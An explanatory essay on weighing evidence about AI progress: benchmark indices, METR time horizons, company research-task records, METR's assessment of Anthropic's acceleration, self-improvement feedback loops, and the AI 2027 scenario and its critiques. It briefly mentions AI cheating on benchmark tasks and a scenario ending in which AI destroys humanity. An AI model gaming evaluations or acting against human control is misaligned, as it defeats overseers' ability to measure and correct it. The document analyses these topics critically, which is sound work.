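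The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that interval covers roughly six months of progress. Despite this uncertainty, the scores show that models have improved a great deal since 2023, but they are often too imprecise to determine which of two rival models is better.

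Forecasters sometimes convert ECI scores into time horizons when METR hasn't tested a model. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that a gain of about five ECI points has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the task length at the top of Gemini 3 Pro's ECI interval is 2.6 times the length at the bottom, before counting any error in the rule.

### What happens with real research tasks

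Testers can avoid choosing artificial tasks by recording what happens to the work people actually hand over. OpenAI did this for its own researchers' coding agents. Between March and October, the agents went from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work and were lowest for some of the work that matters most for building the next model. The 79% for monitoring training runs and the 25% for writing code for inference (running finished models) were near the two extremes. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour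 research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

These records include failures, as a benchmark does, but the tasks aren't fixed. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The invented agent from earlier completes 60% of well-specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If 26% of the tasks people give it are well specified, it succeeds 23% of the time. If people learn what it is good at and start giving it well-specified tasks 72% of the time, it succeeds 46% of the time. All of OpenAI's reported rise could in principle come from such a change in tasks, without any improvement in the agent.

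That probably isn't the main explanation, because models improved a lot on fixed benchmarks over the same months. The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers were assigning agents more complex and longer-running tasks. If tasks also got harder within each range of lengths, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. OpenAI could largely settle this by running its March agents on a sample of October's tasks.

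#### Naam's comparison

Naam uses these records, together with a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model, to argue that benchmark time horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The time horizons he derives from ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

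OpenAI agrees that there is a gap, and reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection, as Newsroom America notes. Naam also adjusted his OpenAI figure in AI's favor, raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. It is unclear how much of the 33-fold difference is due to the agents and how much is due to the measurements.

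Part of the gap probably comes from how human time is measured. METR times skilled people who are often new to the problem, and someone who already knows the code can be much faster. Naam reports estimates that METR's times could be as much as ten times those of an expert in the particular field. If OpenAI's estimates of task length reflect how long its own researchers would need, up to a tenfold difference comes from who is being timed rather than how well the agents perform. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would close those in six or seven months, compared with about a year and a half for the full 33-fold gap. Ten is the top of the estimated range, though, so the true gap is probably between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

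The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because Naam converts these models' ECI scores instead of using METR's direct measurements, and the conversion introduces errors.

His choice of 80% success also matters, particularly for his claim that real-world time horizons are growing slowly. A rough check is possible with only the four success rates that OpenAI highlighted. Placing each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points gives:

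| | March | October | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The time horizon at 50% success doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend, but at 80% success it hardly changes. The same data can therefore support "rapid progress on real work" or "almost no progress on real work", depending on which success rate is used.

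The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than the nearest ones in the calculation. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% figure would have barely changed. Naam had monthly data and more detail, so his own estimates are better founded than this check. But his 80% comparison alone doesn't show that agents became considerably more useful for tasks of several hours.

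The gap is still large at the 50% level. If the working week that Faisal reports for Astra refers to 50% success, as METR's best-known figures do, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI. So Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as the length of job that an agent can take over at work. His figures are weaker evidence that the benchmarks mismeasure the pace of improvement.

Different definitions of success can also widen or narrow the gap. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data still needed human intervention. A company that counts those tasks as successes will report a much higher success rate than one that counts only unaided work. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

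### Sampling paid work

OpenAI's records cover one unusual workplace. For claims about other jobs, a better test is a fixed sample of work that somebody has already paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published one such sample, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

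The best agent at the launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240. Models were already scoring very well on many older benchmarks, so this is good evidence that those scores did not then carry over to this kind of work. It is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because AI can improve enormously in about a year, as it did on FrontierMath Tier 4. Quoting the 2.5% as a current limit is selective in the same way as promoting AI with a chosen success.

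Even this benchmark covers only selected tasks. It excludes freelance work that requires conversation with the client, such as tutoring, because testers would struggle to repeat it identically for every agent. Many of its projects also depend on handling images, video or three-dimensional models, so an agent could fail nearly all of them and still be very good at the programming that matters for AI research.

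#### When the claim is about cost

An agent that can do a job may still cost more than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and separate estimates by an AI model, METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up by humans cost about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record.

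The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The human figure is very uncertain, and METR started the models from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains remained. Still, the test includes the cost of failed ideas, which took up most of the human contributors' time and which a video of one clever improvement would leave out.

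### Matching the series to the claim

| Claim | Series that can check it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably does a particular kind of task | Success rate on a fixed sample of that task | Who chose the sample, and whether the answers were public |
| AI can do software tasks that take people a day or a week | METR's time horizon | The success rate, the version of the task collection, and how METR counted cheating |
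| AI models are improving in general | Epoch Capabilities Index | The confidence interval, and whether the gain appears on several benchmarks |
| AI has good research judgement | METR's evaluation-design and philosophy tasks | Who graded the work, and how people did on the same task |
| Agents can take over research tasks at an AI company | OpenAI's and Google's records, by length and kind of task | Changes in what people delegate, and whether success includes human help |
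| AI can replace freelancers | Remote Labor Index | The date of the agents, and which kinds of work are missing |
| AI is cheaper than people | METR's expenditure horizon | Whether the costs include failed attempts on both sides |

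## Testing whether progress has sped up

A series such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can show that AI models are improving. To test whether they are improving *faster*, an analyst has to compare its slope in two periods. The result depends heavily on where the analyst divides the periods, and anyone who has already seen the chart will be tempted to choose the point where the line seems to bend.

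### One slope or two

The usual test fits two descriptions to the same scores. The first is a straight line:

score = a + b × t

The second lets the line bend at a date T:

score = a + b × t + c × (time since T, counted as zero before T)

This line rises by b points per period before T and by b + c afterwards, so the new pace is (b + c) ÷ b times the old one.

Suppose a tester scores the best available model every six months and gets 100, 105, 107, 112, 116, 125, 131, 141 and 148. The best-fitting straight line rises by 6.0 points per half-year, and its squared errors add up to 70. A line that bends at the fifth reading rises by 4.0 points per half-year before the bend and 8.1 after it, and its squared errors add up to 5.

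A line that can bend will always fit at least as well as one that can't, so the tester has to penalise it for the extra freedom. A common way is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower value is better:

BIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of readings and k is the number of quantities the tester fitted. The straight line has k = 2 and a BIC of 22.9. The bent line has k = 4, because the tester also fitted the second slope and the date of the bend. Its BIC is much lower, at 3.2, which is strong evidence for a bend in this example.

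Real series are noisier, and searching for the best date makes false alarms more likely. If a test at one date wrongly finds a bend 5% of the time, ten independent tests would find at least one about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates mostly repeat each other, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the date in advance, for a reason unrelated to the scores. Failing that, they can simulate thousands of steady series with the same amount of noise, search each one for its best bend, and count how often that bend is as large as the one in the real data.

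Another safeguard is to fit each curve to some of the scores and see which best predicts the rest. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. It found acceleration on three of its four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

A one-time jump can also look like a lasting speedup. If models usually gain 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds an extra 5, that year's gain is 15 points, or 1.5 times the old rate. If models then gain 10 points in each of the next two years, the jump didn't change the pace, but nobody can know this until those models arrive.

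### The bend of 2024

The best ECI score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than it had before, according to Epoch AI. It now rises by about 15 points a year, which implies a rate of about 8 points a year before the change. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, which is enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Both series sped up in 2024, but by very different amounts.

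The ECI's bend, in April 2024, comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. That isn't a serious conflict, because the bend's date is only an estimate fitted to noisy scores. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat April 2024 as the known start of any change.

This acceleration is poor evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In April 2024 the best models had time horizons of minutes, so they could have given researchers only limited help. A new training method is a more plausible cause, and such a method can cause a one-time increase in the pace.

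The pace since then looks steady. Epoch AI finds that the best score has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Its table also shows how easily someone could find a different rate by choosing a short period:

| From | To | Days | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 23 |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | 16 | 2.4 | 55 |
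| o1-mini | o3 | 216 | 10.4 | 18 |

Measuring over a longer period makes the estimated rate more reliable, but it can still be misleading. The record rose from 150 points for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Someone could present this as a new acceleration from 14 points a year. But if each score is uncertain by about plus or minus two points, as several in Epoch AI's table are, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 19. The calculation also starts and ends with models chosen as prominent releases.

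### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a second, more recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Extracts that Zvi reproduces also list staff surveys, counts of code, spending on agents, and records of who had contributed to which advances. Anthropic declined a few requests for material it considered too sensitive. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it didn't ask to.

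METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the day most Anthropic employees got access. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Including them makes a lasting change of pace a more likely explanation than a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, though outsiders can't test these models.

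#### How firm the 1.9 is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in the models' individual scores. AI capability has no natural unit, so the result also depends on how the analysis is done. METR tried other methods, including different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these methods fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

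When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and the 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

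A slow start can also inflate the ratio, even when the scores are accurate. In a hypothetical case, one company's models gain 10 points a year and then 19, while its rivals' models gain 14 throughout. The company is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast as its rivals. Part of its acceleration could come from adopting methods its rivals already had. METR's reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration include an unusually low early growth rate and AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers. METR also gives reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

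METR based its overall judgement on everything it saw. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Zvi, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it is hard to argue that METR simply found what it was looking for. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

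#### A figure just below two

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It said the speedup might plausibly have passed two, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

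A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a factor of 1.3. The statement may have been accurate, but it made the acceleration seem smaller than the company's own estimate. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The factor of 2 matters because it is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

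### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the old rate, that share implies it would be improving them at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR calls its 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on the share.

Increased spending could also explain an apparent speed-up. Todd describes a flywheel in which AI companies earn more revenue, spend it on more computing power, and use that to build better models. Before METR's report, he thought it was too early to tell whether AI was accelerating, because the apparent jump at Mythos was one data point and a larger training run might explain it. But spending was already rising during the old trend, so it could make the line steeper only by rising faster, and METR is confident that training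 compute didn't grow faster.

That doesn't rule out other effects of spending, such as hiring, which one researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. If so, a chart that dates the acceleration to October 2025 doesn't show when AI's contribution became important.

AI also mostly assisted human researchers. Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

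### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. They voted with emoji reactions, and Infobae reports that METR treated the results as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

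Even if every answer were right, it would measure something different from the company's pace. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on work that employees do themselves, and half on waiting for training runs and experiments. If AI speeds up a share s of the project by a factor m, then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ m)

If s is one half, the project goes 1.71 times as fast when m is 6 and 1.85 times as fast when m is 12. Doubling employees' productivity from sixfold to twelvefold speeds up the project by only 8% here. So a company whose employees are twelve times as productive could be moving only about twice as fast, but we can't infer one figure from the other without knowing s.

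METR has also distrusted a staff survey used to argue that AI was *less* capable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and criticised the survey behind it for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

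Counts of code are more objective, but someone still has to estimate how much research output they represent. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. He assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the true effect is smaller.

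#### What controlled trials can add

A randomised trial doesn't rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, but it can have its own selection problem. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It started another trial that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These were probably the people AI helped most, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. METR no longer trusts its newer data to show the present effect, and anyone who quotes the earlier slowdown as current is relying on a result from early-2025 tools.

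One solution is to let everyone use AI and vary only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than an emoji poll, but it comes from a pilot with one task, scored only by the script's running time, so it doesn't show how much either model helps someone choose what to research.

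### Redaction as selection

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is selection even if nobody meant to mislead, because the public saw only evidence that Anthropic didn't object to.

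Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the details would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a tradeoff that the company was still weighing. The argument is reasonable, since a proven method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to any laboratory. It also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

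The redacted evidence doesn't seem to have raised METR's estimate much, because METR's overall figure of about 2 is close to the public benchmark figure of 1.9. It may well have made METR more confident, and Zvi reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

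The redactions probably weaken the public case about causes more than the case about pace. McCandlish said that what Anthropic didn't want to share was exactly what is driving the speed-up. Readers can see the AECI estimate and its range, but for the 80% share they mostly have to trust METR. As a safeguard, Anthropic had no say over METR's conclusions, and METR could disclose when a conclusion depended on something it had to leave out.

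Anthropic had met the same difficulty when it explained the jump at Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company's account of interviews with the people responsible for the advances, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". This hidden evidence supported human researchers as the cause, whereas the hidden evidence in the other case helped METR to credit AI. The analysis also notes that Anthropic probably used more training compute for Mythos.

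McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. The report would be most useful if it gave a score and an internal release date for each model, with the uncertainty. Outsiders could then repeat the test for a bend and see how much the result depends on the date or on any one model.

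### When acceleration sustains itself

An AI takeoff sustains itself only if each gain in capability increases research output enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, so a doubling in the pace of progress is not enough on its own.

In a simple model, each doubling of AI capability multiplies research output by f, because better AI does more of the work. It also multiplies the amount of research needed for the next doubling by d, because researchers have used up easier ideas. Then:

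time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ f

If f is larger than d, the doublings get shorter. If d is larger, they get longer.

Suppose a laboratory used to double its models' capability every 12 months, and new coding agents then cut this to six. In one version of the future, each further doubling raises research output by 20% while the next one needs 50% more research, so each takes 1.25 times as long as the last. In the other version, the numbers are reversed, and each takes 0.8 times as long:

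| Doubling | The speed-up dies out (f = 1.2, d = 1.5) | The speed-up compounds (f = 1.5, d = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 12 months | 12 months |
| First with the agents | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Third | 9.4 months | 3.8 months |
| Fourth | 11.7 months | 3.1 months |
| Fifth | 14.6 months | 2.5 months |

After the first fast doubling, the two laboratories look identical, since AI has doubled the pace of both. By the end of the fifth, the first laboratory has taken 49 months and is slower than when it started, while the second has made the same progress in 20 months. If the second pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months, which is impossible. Chips, experiments or something else would eventually slow it, but a great deal could change before then.

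The model leaves out growth in staff and computing power, which in practice offsets some of the rising difficulty. A laboratory whose speed-up faded would therefore be more likely to return towards its old trend than to fall below it. Nobody outside the companies has good measurements of f and d. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

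*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses more complex versions of this loop and describes each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Whether the process accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. If 10% better AI makes researchers 5% more productive, and that makes AI a further 3% better, the product is 0.3. The first gain of 10% leads to further gains of 3%, 0.9% and so on, for a total of about 14% including the first. If the product were 1.2, each gain would be larger than the one before.

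Cunningham and colleagues did a rough calculation in September 2026 and concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. METR's report came out seven weeks later, but a doubling at Anthropic doesn't contradict their conclusion, because AI can raise the pace a lot while the product stays below one, as in the column where the speed-up dies out. A better test would be whether Anthropic's pace rises again without an equally large increase in people or computing power.

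They also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other economically valuable work. A loop could then be visible in AECI but have much smaller effects elsewhere.

### How often technology has jumped before

Some people expect takeoff to be a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for such jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and one invention added 300, the jump would equal 150 years of progress.

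*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly and abruptly added more than a century of progress on some measure, and another five added between ten and a hundred years. An AI Impacts (2015) page, last updated in 2021, lists the same ten large jumps and 53 smaller or less clear events. Technology therefore does not always advance smoothly, and nobody can dismiss a sudden leap in AI by assuming that it does.

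The ten jumps in 37 trends don't give the chance of such a jump in AI, because AI Impacts found some of its cases by asking for jumps. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered people between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples, and a footnote in Grace's update mentions bounties still owed to people who had sent some in. If contributors had considered 500 trends and suggested the 37 that looked most promising, the ten jumps would be 27% of the trends suggested but only 2% of those considered. AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019) adds that different people contributed over at least four years, so they may not all have searched in the same way.

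It is also unclear what to divide the count by. If the 37 trends covered an average of 100 years each, ten jumps would mean one for every 370 years of a trend, or about 0.3% a year. An event counted if it produced a jump on at least one interesting measure. AI has dozens of benchmarks, so a jump on one of them is much more likely than a jump on an index that combines them all. The sample is better evidence that such large jumps are uncommon, because at least 27 of the 37 trends had no century-sized jump, unless single events caused jumps in several trends, even though people had gone looking for jumps.

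None of the recent changes in AI comes close to this scale. Making two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend, and making eight months of progress in two months, as it did with Mythos Preview, puts it six months ahead. To get even ten years ahead within a year, the company would have to improve its models 11 times as fast as it used to. AI Impacts' history is therefore relevant to predictions of an overnight leap, but it has little bearing on whether a pace that has doubled will double again.

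## Checking scenarios and dated forecasts

A laboratory's doubled pace shows only what happened in the past year, so anyone forecasting when AI will take over research altogether has to project that pace forward. They can give the forecast as a date or as a scenario, which is a detailed story of one possible future, told event by event. The detail makes the future easier to picture, but each added event also has to happen, which makes the story less likely to come true as written.

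### Why a detailed story persuades

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The probability of both events can't be higher than that of the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

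Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy. In another of their tests, people ranked how likely different results were for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final. 72% of the people thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

Some of the people who answered the tennis question may have read "lose the first set" as "lose the first set and then the match", which would make their ranking reasonable. That can't explain the forecasters' answers, since each of them saw only one version. A better explanation is that the invasion gave the second group a reason for a diplomatic break that the first group hadn't thought of. If so, the first group's 0.14% may have been too low. An AI scenario can similarly help readers by showing them how an outcome they had dismissed could happen. Readers can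 then raise their estimate of the outcome, as long as they give the scenario a lower probability than the outcome.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new about it. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major end-of-season game than people who imagined a bad season.

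A long scenario has readers imagine one outcome for an hour or more. It isn't clear how much this changes beliefs about AI, since the vivid story in Field's small survey changed experts' beliefs no more than a WIRED article did. A reader can guard against any such effect by writing down a probability for the outcome before starting, then asking which facts in the story justify any change.

### What eight likely steps add up to

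Suppose a scenario reaches superintelligence in eight steps, and each step looks 90% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all eight happen is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A reader who finds every step convincing should still expect that at least one probably won't happen.

The steps in an AI scenario usually aren't independent, though. A company whose AI writes excellent code is also more likely to have the money and computing power for later steps. With each step at 90%, the answer depends heavily on how the failures overlap:

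| How the steps are related | Chance that all eight happen |
|---|---|
| No two failures ever occur together | 20% |
| The steps are independent | 43% |
| Either all eight happen or none do | 90% |

The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. If the first of eight steps is 90% likely, and each later step is 97% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 73%.

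Multiplying can also understate the chance of the outcome, because it may also come about in other ways. If the eight-step story has a 43% chance, and superintelligence would arrive some other way in 30% of the futures where the story fails, the total is 60%. The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. A sceptic could divide the same story into 30 steps, give each 90%, and conclude that it has only a 4% chance. Both sides can therefore get a number they like by choosing how to divide the story, and a reader should check whether the later probabilities assume that the earlier steps have happened.

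### What AI 2027 claimed

The best-known AI scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its AI than it could without AI. By early 2027 a newer model triples that progress, and in March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than the best humans. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings, one where AI destroys humanity and one where people slow down and keep control.

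Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that the scenario's events would probably happen in 2027. Its first footnote, quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says that the scenario shows roughly the authors' mode and that their medians were later. The mode is the single most likely date, while the median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecast gives superintelligence an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 76% chance that superintelligence won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

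Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the co-author saw about an 80% chance of events going more slowly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland also says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story provides specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but being able to picture the events of 2027 in detail is no evidence that they will happen.

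### The curve behind the date

A separate forecast supported the scenario's dates. One of its two methods started with METR's time horizons. The forecasters estimated how long a task AI could currently complete, how quickly that length was growing, and how long a task AI would have to complete to count as a superhuman coder. They then ran the calculation many times with different values from ranges they considered plausible, producing a spread of dates for the superhuman coder's arrival.

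The results depended heavily on how task length was assumed to grow. In some runs growth was exponential, so every doubling took the same time, while in others it was "superexponential", so each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters reasoned that an AI which can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, and that an AI able to do everything would have no limit on task length.

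If the first doubling takes T months, then:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10 × T. With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The next table shows how long it would take an AI to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, from three very different starting points:

| Time horizon at the start | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
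|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

Under this curve, an AI that could do only one-second tasks would be just eight months behind one that could do 15-minute tasks. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape and hardly at all on what AI can do now.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is mainly about problems of this kind. Its author, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued that the superexponential curve had little justification and that several quite different curves could fit METR's few data points. The critique also found that the code ignored part of the method described in the forecast. The AI 2027 team had also shared a graph of METR's data with a curve that didn't come from their model, though readers could reasonably have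 assumed it did. Lifland later apologised for the graph and agreed that it should have been labelled more clearly.

AI Futures Project replied to the sensitivity objection that the medians still ranged from 2027 to 2035 when critics varied the starting time horizon. The range was wide because the model also included runs with exponential growth. The objection applies fully only to the superexponential runs, but the early dates came largely from those runs.

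#### What the corrections changed

In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project admitted "a few outright errors". With Lifland's settings, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the time horizon method's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

The forecasters still rejected the conclusion that the model was bad. AI Futures Project compared the scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting how it would go. It also argued that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Other defenders said that the authors had reached their view by other means and used the model to check that this view didn't conflict with known trends.

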